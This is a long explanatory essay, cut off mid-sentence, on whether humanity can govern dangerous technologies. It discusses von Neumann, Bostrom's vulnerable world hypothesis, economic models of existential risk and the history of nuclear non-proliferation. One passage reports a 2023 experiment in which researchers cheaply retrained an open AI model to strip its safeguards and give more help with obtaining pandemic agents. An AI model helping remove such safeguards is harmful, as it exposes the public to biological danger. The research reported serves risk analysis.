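# Humanity's collective capacity to manage dangerous technologies: whether it is sufficient, and how it could be built

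## What collective capacity consists of and why it tends to be undersupplied

Some technologies can do harm that no single country can contain. Nuclear weapons are the oldest clear example, and people now worry about engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for the same reason. Containing such harm takes collective capacity, which is humanity's ability to detect a threat, judge it, agree on what to do, enforce the agreement and respond when prevention fails, all in time. Scholars, officials and technologists disagree about whether humanity has enough of this capacity and how to build more.

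John von Neumann's *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) set out this worry in close to its modern form, before most of the technologies discussed here existed. Von Neumann was a mathematician who had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos and then joined the US Atomic Energy Commission. He argued that industrial societies had long absorbed the strain of new technology by expanding geographically. Faster transport and communication led to larger markets, armies and states, but not to faster decisions, because people's reaction times and habits stayed the same. By the 1950s, he argued, this expansion had reached the limits of the earth's size, and a small advance in nuclear weapons could settle a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure.

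Von Neumann thought it hopeless to ban dangerous techniques while keeping useful ones, because the two lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". Governments that try to keep military science apart from open science manage it for perhaps five years. A ban would also have to hold worldwide, since a forbidden technique may have military value and whoever breaks the ban would gain by it. An authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only in a world that had already settled its political quarrels. Von Neumann's main objection was that prohibition runs against the whole spirit of an industrial civilisation. He saw "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" as the remaining option, and asked whether humanity could "produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed".

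Parts of the essay have aged badly. Von Neumann thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected deliberate control of the climate at about the same time, though he warned that most first guesses about such changes are wrong. His case against bans holds up better but overreaches. It is persuasive about knowledge, and the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, makes the same point about biology. He argues that a researcher who learns to control how a virus spreads or evades the immune system, in order to deliver a gene therapy, can usually use the same knowledge to make a virus more dangerous. The case is less persuasive about products, since manufacturers were able to give up CFCs, the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer, and still make refrigerators.

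Von Neumann's most hopeful answer to whether humanity can survive technology was that the species had faced similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to come through them. This is weak evidence, because any species able to examine its own record must have survived so far.

### Five tasks and a measure of delay

"Adjustment" is vague, so it helps to break it into the five tasks. Fire safety involves all five. Smoke alarms detect a fire, and investigators detect that one kind of wall panel is often present in deadly fires. Somebody then has to judge whether the panel is dangerous enough to justify the cost of replacing it. A legislature or standards body agrees on a building code. Inspectors enforce the code, with the power to close a building, and the fire brigade responds when prevention fails.

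Nielsen observes that societies manage fire by changing the materials, buildings and institutions around the match, rather than by making matches safe. He puts American spending on this at more than $300 billion a year as of 2014. His source is a study of the total cost of fire, so the figure probably includes losses as well as precautions, but the precautions are expensive either way.

Strength in one task does not make up for weakness in another. An excellent alarm is of little use in a town without a fire brigade. A town also has a government to support all five tasks, which the world lacks. International rules bind only the states that accept them, and inspectors usually need permission from the state they are inspecting.

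*Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yang and Sandberg, 2023) argues for treating the performance of human groups as shared infrastructure that helps against many dangers at once, whereas most discussion takes one danger at a time. Part of its evidence comes from experiments in which small groups did tasks as different as brainstorming, negotiation, mathematics and moral reasoning. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in performance. This is suggestive evidence about detecting and judging dangers, but much weaker evidence about agreeing on and enforcing a response, because a small group in a laboratory has no rival armies and no treaty to police.

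A few persistent scientists can sometimes detect a danger and raise the alarm before international organisations react. Clair Patterson and his network did this for lead in the environment, and Paul Crutzen, Sherwood Rowland, Mario Molina and their colleagues did it for the ozone layer. The tasks that follow detection need far more people, most of whom have other priorities.

We also measure whether a response comes "in time" by its lag, which in every case below means the years from the first credible public warning to the first binding rule, and to the first working check on compliance. If scientists publish a warning in 1970, states adopt a binding ban in 1980 and inspectors first visit a site in 1995, the lag is 10 years to the rule and 25 to the check. For the 15 years in between, states have to trust one another to comply with the ban.

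The lag between the first credible warning and a rule is a crude measure. People can disagree about which warning was the first credible one, and a rule made quickly may be a bad one. Whether a lag is long also depends on how fast the danger develops. Ten years is long for a technique that laboratories can copy within months, but less so for a gas that accumulates over decades.

### Safety that firms sell and safety that they do not

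Markets often provide safety without any collective effort. Passengers notice air crashes, know whom to blame and can switch airlines, so airlines and aircraft makers have strong reasons to prevent crashes. Nielsen reports that deaths per airline passenger have fallen by a factor of roughly 50 in 50 years. He once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change they would make if they could make any. The answer was rear-facing seats, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines won't install them because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes this as a sign of how strong market demand for safety is. It also shows the limit of that demand, since airlines don't adopt safety measures that customers won't accept.

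Aviation, too, depends on more than the market. Firms do much of the work, but they rely on public rules and infrastructure. *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, a chapter on the economics of globalisation, notes in passing that aircraft could not cross borders as safely as they do without carefully harmonised national aviation services.

Firms have less incentive to make products safe when the harm is slow, hard to trace or falls on somebody other than the customer. Asbestos, for example, injures people long after the sale, and air pollution injures people who bought nothing. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term non-market safety for protection that firms have no short-term commercial interest in supplying, such as seat-belt laws, which many car companies opposed for a long time. Markets can even replace a harm that customers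 notice with one that they don't. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers replaced it with CFCs, which were safer for customers but damaged the ozone layer, a problem that took decades to understand.

Economists' standard remedy is a tax equal to the damage, which makes the seller pay for the harm. It works only if somebody can estimate the damage in money. Nielsen points out that the official American estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon emissions was roughly $50 under President Obama, less than $10 under President Trump in his first term and over $200 under President Biden. Carbon is a comparatively easy case, because people can at least measure the emissions. Estimating the damage is even harder for a technology whose dangers nobody has yet seen.

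### Why countries wait for one another

A national government can provide much of what its markets fail to supply, but for worldwide dangers the same problem arises among countries instead of firms. Protection against such a danger is often a global public good, meaning something that benefits every country whether or not it helped to pay, such as an intact ozone layer. The World Economic Forum's *Responding to global risks* describes the reduction of global risks as a global public good and predicts free riding by countries that benefit but leave others to pay.

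Suppose a measure costs 10 billion dollars and averts an expected worldwide loss of 100 billion. The measure is well worth its cost to the world as a whole, but a country that would bear 5 per cent of the loss gains only 5 billion, so paying the whole bill would leave it 5 billion worse off. No country will pay alone unless its share of the loss exceeds the cost divided by the total benefit, which here is 10 per cent.

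If twenty such countries share the cost, each pays half a billion and gains 5 billion, so every government has reason to sign. But a government that expects the other nineteen to pay anyway can keep its half billion and get the same protection. A government that doubts the others will pay has a different reason to hold back, because half a billion on its own buys nothing. Economists call this second problem the assurance problem, and a treaty has to deal with both. Trade agreements are easier to enforce because a country that breaks one can expect its partner to retaliate in kind, whereas nobody can withhold the ozone layer's protection from a country that breaks an ozone treaty.

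Governments also have a weak incentive to prevent losses that are unlikely in any given year. A yearly chance of one in a hundred of losing 10 trillion dollars is an expected loss of 100 billion a year. But a government that pays to remove that risk spends money every year, and in 99 years out of 100 there would have been no disaster anyway. *Human Proof Our Global Governance System*, a note from UNU-CPR, the United Nations University's policy research centre, attributes such neglect partly to evolved human short-sightedness. That may be right, but facing an election in four years is reason enough for an official to neglect the risk.

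Not every global public good goes short in the same way. The economist Scott Barrett sorts them in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) by whose effort counts, and the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, sets out several of the examples:

- Single best effort: one country can supply the good for everybody, as with a system for deflecting an asteroid. A capable country may gain enough to pay alone, but where several are capable, each would rather another did.
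- Weakest link: the outcome depends on the country that does least, as with the eradication of polio. One failed state can undo the work of all the rest, even if its government is willing.
- Aggregate effort: the outcome depends on the sum of what countries do, as with the ozone layer and the climate. Few contributions are large enough to decide the result, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others.
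- Mutual restraint: states agree on what they ought not to do. A state that secretly breaks the agreement may gain an edge over those that keep it, so suspicion can wreck the arrangement even when nobody is cheating.

Von Neumann had the last of these in mind when he wrote about bans, and it is why verification (checking that does not rely on trust) matters so much for weapons. One danger can involve several types. In a pandemic, a single country's laboratories may design a vaccine for the world, but stamping out the disease still depends on the places with the weakest health services.

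There are two objections to relying too heavily on this framework. Yang and Sandberg find models of this kind too narrow because they typically assume a few types of player with fixed rules, while real groups change how they interact and can sometimes achieve more together than their members could separately. Anomaly objects to Barrett's extension of the concept to bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, replying that it is unclear how many people have any informed opinion on these, let alone want them stopped. This second objection matters for new technologies. The calculation above assumes that everyone accepts the figure of 100 billion. Where governments disagree about whether a technology is dangerous at all, a country that declines to pay may not believe the loss would occur, and penalties for free riders would not persuade it.

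### Knowing too little, then moving too late

That kind of disagreement is most common when a technology is young. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a society could change a technology's course cheaply, but it knows too little about the effects to decide which change to make. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs are all examples of this.

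Expertise reduces the early ignorance but does not remove it. Nielsen recounts that when the United States tested its Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb in 1954, the designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. These designers probably knew as much about such weapons as anyone alive. The United Nations' scientific panel has reported a similar problem with AI, where evidence comes late.

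The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules and institutions that govern it. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, in *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, use the phrase "adaptive inefficiency" for institutions that trail far behind events. Nielsen adds that defences against new threats often need a response from the whole of society, which moves only as fast as institutions do. People often confuse the pacing problem with Collingridge's dilemma, which even a legislature that could act overnight would face, because it would not know what to enact. The pacing problem delays the steps that follow that judgement, such as ratifying a treaty and training inspectors, which could take years even in a society with perfect foresight. Both problems lengthen the lag between a technology and its governance.

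Nielsen's own account contains a partial answer to his worry about undersupply. He thinks people respond better to a threat the worse they believe it is, and he counts the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, clean-air laws and the ozone agreements among humanity's greatest achievements. Fear can therefore shorten a lag in response, but only if people share it, and he notes that some firms with money at stake sow doubt about the threat.

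Collingridge advised preferring technologies and policies that are easy to correct once people discover a mistake, which is close to von Neumann's long run of small decisions. This advice suits dangers that grow gradually and that people can survive and learn from. It helps much less when a technology's first serious failure is a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology would make such devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance became far stronger.

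## The argument that present capacity is not enough, and its critics

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People cannot un-invent a technology, so in his view humanity is hoping that the urn contains no black ball.

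In his main thought experiment, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make, but physicists learned this only after Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the imagined case, Szilard would want to keep the easy method secret, but he could persuade other physicists not to publish only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If a government believed him and closed the physics departments, the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would work it out. After explosions in a few cities, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute anyone who kept the materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version. In the pessimistic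 one, law and order breaks down altogether.

Nuclear bombs may be simpler to design than they seem. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) recalls that Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, spoke of a way to make a bomb that was so simple he did not want to describe it. At least two people then came up with plausible designs. Nielsen suggests that the scarcity of fissile material may have kept anyone from building one.

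### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
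- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems among states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts more than a decade. That many deaths would now be about 1.2 billion, which as a share of population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza. He deliberately sets the threshold well short of extinction, because he wants to know what would justify drastic changes to the world order. He thinks that even people who distrust surveillance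 would accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent destruction on this scale.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. No record of safe inventions, however long, could refute it, because the next invention might always be a black ball. The hypothesis is therefore more useful for planning than for forecasting.

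### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by who causes the disaster and why, since this determines what might prevent it.

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly cause it, as with "easy nukes". The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape, but if they could use that year to make a germ that kills billions, one success anywhere would be enough to cause mass destruction.

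In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, each superpower could expect to retaliate after an attack, largely because missile submarines were hard to find. If some technology had made submarines easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whichever side struck first might have escaped retaliation. Each side would then have had reason to attack just because it feared the other would.

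Type-2b covers harm from very many people, each of whom does a little damage for ordinary reasons. Bostrom imagines a "worse global warming" in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that temperatures rise by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. The small contributions of individual drivers and farmers would then add up to a catastrophe.

Type-0 is an accident that nobody foresees. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment triggers a process that turns the planet into an exotic form of matter. Analysts give this a negligible chance, but Bostrom points out that their analysis could contain an error, as the yield calculation for the Castle Bravo bomb did. He reserves this type for cases where even well-coordinated people would have gone ahead. If the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, they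 might still have tested it for fear of a German bomb. Bostrom would count that as Type-2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision.

In terms of the five tasks, Type-0 is a failure to judge, and Type-1 is mainly a failure to enforce within states. The two kinds of Type-2 are failures to agree and enforce among states.

### Four remedies and the arithmetic of policing

Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world, one of which is to restrict technology. He dismisses a general halt as unrealistic and as an existential catastrophe in itself, but he supports avoiding particularly dangerous lines of work. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power is not worth an easier route to a bomb. He also favours differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous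 ones. This can provide more time, but it does not solve the problem if attack remains permanently easier than defence.

Another remedy is to change people's motives. This could help with Type-2a, where the actors are few, since a safe first strike would be much less alarming between countries that got on as well as Finland and Sweden. It does little for Type-1. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of would-be destroyers, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive, a range of nearly four powers of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of destroyers needed to cause it lies between the old total and the new one, and a factor of two covers about 8 per cent of that range.

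Bostrom regards extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance as the only general remedies. Policing deals with Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which an individual or small group could cause mass destruction, and governance deals with incentives among states. A germ that one person could release would require both, because one country that declined to police its laboratories would endanger the rest.

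A simple calculation shows why ordinary policing would not do. Suppose a million people are able to cause a catastrophe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year. The expected number of attempts is one a year, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. If every attempt that the police miss succeeds, the risk falls as follows:

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of a catastrophe in one year | Chance over a century |
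|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | Almost certain |
| 99% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 1% |

If all eight billion people had this ability, there would be 8,000 attempts a year. To keep the risk over a century to 1 per cent, police would have to stop all but about one in 80 million attempts.

These results depend heavily on how many people would try. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual, but nobody has measured this. At one in a billion a year, the same million people would make one attempt every thousand years, and the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent with no policing. The table also assumes that every attempt succeeds unless the police stop it, though real attempts often fail. Nielsen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, many of them well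 educated. Some of its members were working to bring about the apocalypse. Police found enough sarin nerve agent to kill more than four million people, but the cult's attacks killed dozens. This is good evidence both that such motives exist and that skill has so far been scarce.

Bostrom sketches how near-perfect policing might work. Everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software would review the recordings as they arrive, and officers would look into anything suspicious. He calculates that monitoring the whole world would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

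Bostrom doubts that governments would have time to build such a system if they waited for a particular danger to appear. The danger of nuclear war was widely accepted for decades, yet the superpowers managed only limited disarmament. A biological danger might emerge with far less warning. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain how to turn it into a weapon the next. Even a one-year delay between the warning and a new rule would then be too long.

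### How vulnerable, and what AI would change

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen argues that we should ask how vulnerable the world is, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true or false. The level of vulnerability changes as technologies and institutions change. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost. He uses the term "vulnerable world problem" for the task of developing ideas and institutions that can guide technology past such dangers.

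This is a better question for policy because a partial improvement counts as progress. However, Nielsen most fears what he calls "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill nearly everyone. This category is narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis because it fits Type-1 but leaves out the slow accumulation of small harms in Type-2b.

Nielsen worries most about artificial superintelligence, by which he means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thinks such an AI could discover new threats ten or a hundred times faster than people have. Defences would not automatically speed up to match, so the pacing problem would get worse. In the calculation above, AI could increase both the number of people able to cause a catastrophe and the share of attempts that succeed.

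Nielsen does not think that keeping AI under human control would solve this problem. A company can train its own model to refuse dangerous requests, but armies and other developers may want models without such limits. He cites a 2023 experiment in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to give more help with obtaining pandemic agents. The experiment is good evidence that safeguards on open models can be removed cheaply, but weaker evidence that a novice could then produce a pathogen, since laboratory work takes more than advice. Nielsen accepts that AI could also speed up defence, but he is alarmed because nothing guarantees that defence will keep pace with the threats.

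### Whether the remedy is worse than the danger

Bostrom offers no overall verdict on surveillance or world government. He acknowledges that better tools of social control could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might never get the chance to show that an alternative worked better. A surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" and would be dangerous even if nobody intended to use it.

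He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone used the system. He also argues that a system built carefully in calm times might keep a frightened government from building a worse one after an attack. Even if the system raised the overall risk of tyranny, he thinks that risk might be worth accepting.

This last claim is hard to assess because Bostrom set the bar for devastation so low. Civilisation could probably recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, but it might never recover from a tyranny with near-perfect policing, because a system that can stop every plot to destroy a city can also stop every plot against the government. Somebody who cares mostly about the long run could therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the remedy. Bostrom also defines a stricter version, limited to existential catastrophe, which would make the comparison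 fairer but is less likely to be true.

False alarms are another problem. Suppose one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. In a population of eight billion, it would flag about eight million innocent people and at most 8,000 plotters, or at least a thousand innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after a few major cities had been destroyed, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even that ratio would require a false-alarm rate no higher than one in 10,000.

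His two remedies can also work against each other. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states relied on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda, so stronger control at home might make war more likely. He adds that one superpower able to impose its will on everyone else would count as global governance under the hypothesis. But other states would have strong reasons to resist its rise, which could cause the kind of war that global governance was supposed to prevent.

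The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression could produce more of the people it is meant to stop. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, and that governments should therefore treat preventing totalitarianism as a safety measure.

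A novel cannot show how large such an effect is. If policing stopped 99 per cent of attempts, repression would have to multiply the number of attempts by 100 to cancel the benefit, which seems unlikely. Insiders are a more serious problem. Ye sends her message from the secret military base where she works, and a surveillance state would have many technicians who know how to avoid its cameras.

### Whether dangerous inventions are bound to arrive

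Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object on different grounds in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They accuse the school of thought Bostrom belongs to of technological determinism, the belief that technologies will arrive more or less regardless of what societies choose. If that belief is wrong, a society may be able to leave a dangerous technology undeveloped and so avoid policing the whole population.

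The charge is fair to Bostrom's urn metaphor, in which people draw balls without looking, but less fair to the rest of his paper. He says only that his advice is compatible with plausible forms of determinism, and that even if every possible technology will eventually arrive, it matters whether the protective ones come first. He also revises the metaphor by giving the balls textures that hint at their colour. Nielsen rejects determinism more firmly. He argues that the number of possible designs grows so fast that people will never invent most of them, and that institutions help determine which ones they do invent.

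Ćirković wants researchers to map the possible technologies in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows how the main groups of parts fit together. But the mechanic is working on a machine that already exists and that thousands of people have repaired before. The Castle Bravo designers knew their own field well and still misjudged one isotope. A detailed map of dangerous technologies could also help the people it was meant to stop, and Bostrom warns that risk assessment can spread dangerous information.

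Collective capacity is no less important if technological determinism is false. As von Neumann argued about bans, a decision not to build something has to hold everywhere, because a single laboratory can invent it. Steering technology would depend less on policing individuals and more on judging dangers early and agreeing on limits.

### The record of rising safety

Another, simpler reason to doubt the argument is that people have so far become more powerful and, in many ways, safer. Nielsen states this case well, although he disagrees with it. Societies mostly allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise. He accepts that for every asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. If you had told people in 5000 BCE that individuals would one day have a thousand times their destructive power, they might well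 have expected widespread ruin. Instead, societies developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers.

Economists have found a pattern that could help explain this. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that health's share of spending has risen dramatically as societies have grown richer, and treats the sharp rise in alternative energy research as a similar turn towards safety. On this view, people buy more safety as their incomes rise.

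Nielsen expects that dealing with problems as they arise will work well for AI in the short term, but doubts that it would after a sudden jump in capability, which even experts can fail to predict. For example, Admiral William Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

The fact that a rare catastrophe has not happened is weak evidence that the risk is acceptably low. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 years. But even if the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, which is unacceptably high, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for that long.

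### A model in which growth buys safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the link between wealth and safety to argue formally that people concerned about survival should usually favour faster technological development. They consider only existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare. They call the probability of such a catastrophe per unit of time the hazard rate.

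The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^−X, where X is the hazard rate summed over all future time. If the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, X is infinite and catastrophe is certain. Humanity can have a long future only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

If each level of technology carries its own hazard, a society that spends 50 years at a level with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year adds 0.1 to X, while one that spends 25 years there adds 0.05. Stopping progress would be the worst choice, because society would face the present hazard for ever. On these assumptions, faster progress lowers the total risk, unless advanced technology never becomes safe, in which case it makes no difference.

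This alone gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Their hazard function is

δ = k · Aᵅ · xᵝ

where δ is the hazard rate, k is a constant and A is the level of technology, which also sets the most that society could consume. The planner chooses x, the share of that maximum that people actually consume, and gives up the rest through bans on risky production or spending on services such as pandemic detection. Both exponents are positive, so the hazard rises with technology and with consumption. They assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society can lower the hazard by holding its consumption steady and putting all the gains from new technology into safety. They also assume that β is larger than 1, so that each further sacrifice buys less safety than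 the one before.

When people are poor, extra consumption is worth more to them than extra safety, so the planner sets x at 1, giving up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have a more valuable future to lose, so the planner gives up more consumption and the hazard eventually falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the idea that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops.

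Whether the hazard falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. The benefit of raising consumption, C, by 1 per cent is proportional to C^(1−γ), and the planner has to balance it against a cost proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. If γ is greater than 1, the benefit shrinks towards zero as people grow richer while the value of the future levels off, so the hazard has to shrink too, and humanity has some chance of surviving for good. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard falls too slowly for its total over time to stay finite, and if γ is below 1, it settles at a constant above zero. In both cases catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.

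In their illustration, γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard today is about 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. They chose several of these values to make the curve easy to see, so the figures are not forecasts.

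The planner acts for the whole world, knows how the hazard responds to each choice, and needs neither a treaty nor inspectors. The model therefore assumes most of the capacity that Bostrom thinks the world lacks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Suppose twenty equal countries each choose their own level of safety, the hazard depends on the average of their choices, and each government counts only the benefit to its own people. Each then gives the world's future a twentieth of the weight that the planner would. With the values in the illustration, the hazard keeps rising for about a century longer and peaks at roughly 1.5 per cent a year instead of less than 0.2 per cent. Wealth still makes each country more cautious eventually, but so late that the chance of long-term survival falls from about 65 per cent to about 2 per cent.

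This estimate includes free riding but leaves out rivalry, which could make things worse. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise accepts the Kuznets curve only if nothing, such as a lack of coordination, prevents it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) conclude that the danger from a race to build human-level AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as technology.

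The case for speed also weakens if protective policies improve each year regardless of how fast technology advances. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is A divided by (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time. If technology grows like the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard X is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If it grows like (1 + t)^1.5, X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Slower growth is therefore safer in this example, which is a mathematical version of the pacing problem.

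The argument about spending fewer years at each level also depends on whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. It applies to what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, such as the yearly danger from existing nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from the act of invention, as with Bostrom's urn. If each draw carries the same danger however quickly people make it, drawing faster only brings the danger forward, and stopping could avoid it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. Slower development means more months of exposure at each level of capability, but researchers can use those months for safety work that reduces every later hazard. Which effect is larger depends on the hazards and on how productive safety research is.

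The abstract of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 version makes a more limited claim, that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high, which still allows for growth that is too fast. Aschenbrenner warned in the 2020 version, which he wrote alone, that a catastrophe may be impossible to avert under some conditions. The 2024 paper says that faster development typically raises risk only when it contributes to the danger directly or when policy fails in "sufficiently extreme" ways. How badly policy fails in practice is an empirical question that can't be answered with a model that assumes a single planner.

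## Nuclear weapons: inspectors without disarmament

In 1946 the United States proposed to put atomic energy largely under a single international authority. A committee led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the administrator David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors alone could not police a ban on bombs. If governments kept running their own enrichment plants, inspectors would have to search large lawful programmes for small diversions of material, and every government would suspect the others. The committee wanted an international authority to own or run the dangerous plants. Any national enrichment plant would then be a warning, because no government would have a lawful reason to build one.

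Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations that June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which countries would ban the weapons, destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls afterwards. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Security Council never adopted it.

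The American and Soviet plans each put one side at risk by the order of their steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and stopped work on a bomb while the Americans still had theirs. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. A more flexible negotiator than Baruch would probably have failed too, since Stalin had already ordered a crash programme, which produced a bomb in 1949. The episode supports von Neumann's doubt that a world authority could enforce a ban.

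### A bargain between unequal states

Governments instead built something much weaker. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to spread civilian nuclear technology, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote that technology and check that nobody used it for military purposes. At first the agency could inspect only the reactors and materials that a state had agreed to submit, often because the supplier insisted.

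The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It made the checks compulsory for all members except the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and every member undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Inspectors verify the promise not to acquire weapons, but nobody verifies the undertaking on disarmament, which has no deadline or numerical targets.

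The danger became public in August 1945, when the United States bombed Hiroshima and published an account of how it had made the bomb. The first binding rule against the spread of nuclear weapons, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, took effect 25 years later, in 1970. The first working check took 27 years, until the first full safeguards agreement under the treaty, with Finland, took effect in 1972. Counting the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as the first rule would shorten the 25 years to 18, but that treaty only restricted where states could test. After 81 years, no binding rule requires the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to disarm by any date.

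### What the inspectors count

Safeguards have more in common with auditing than with detective work. A state declares its nuclear material and the places where it keeps it, and inspectors check the accounts against what they find. For each part of a plant they calculate the material unaccounted for:

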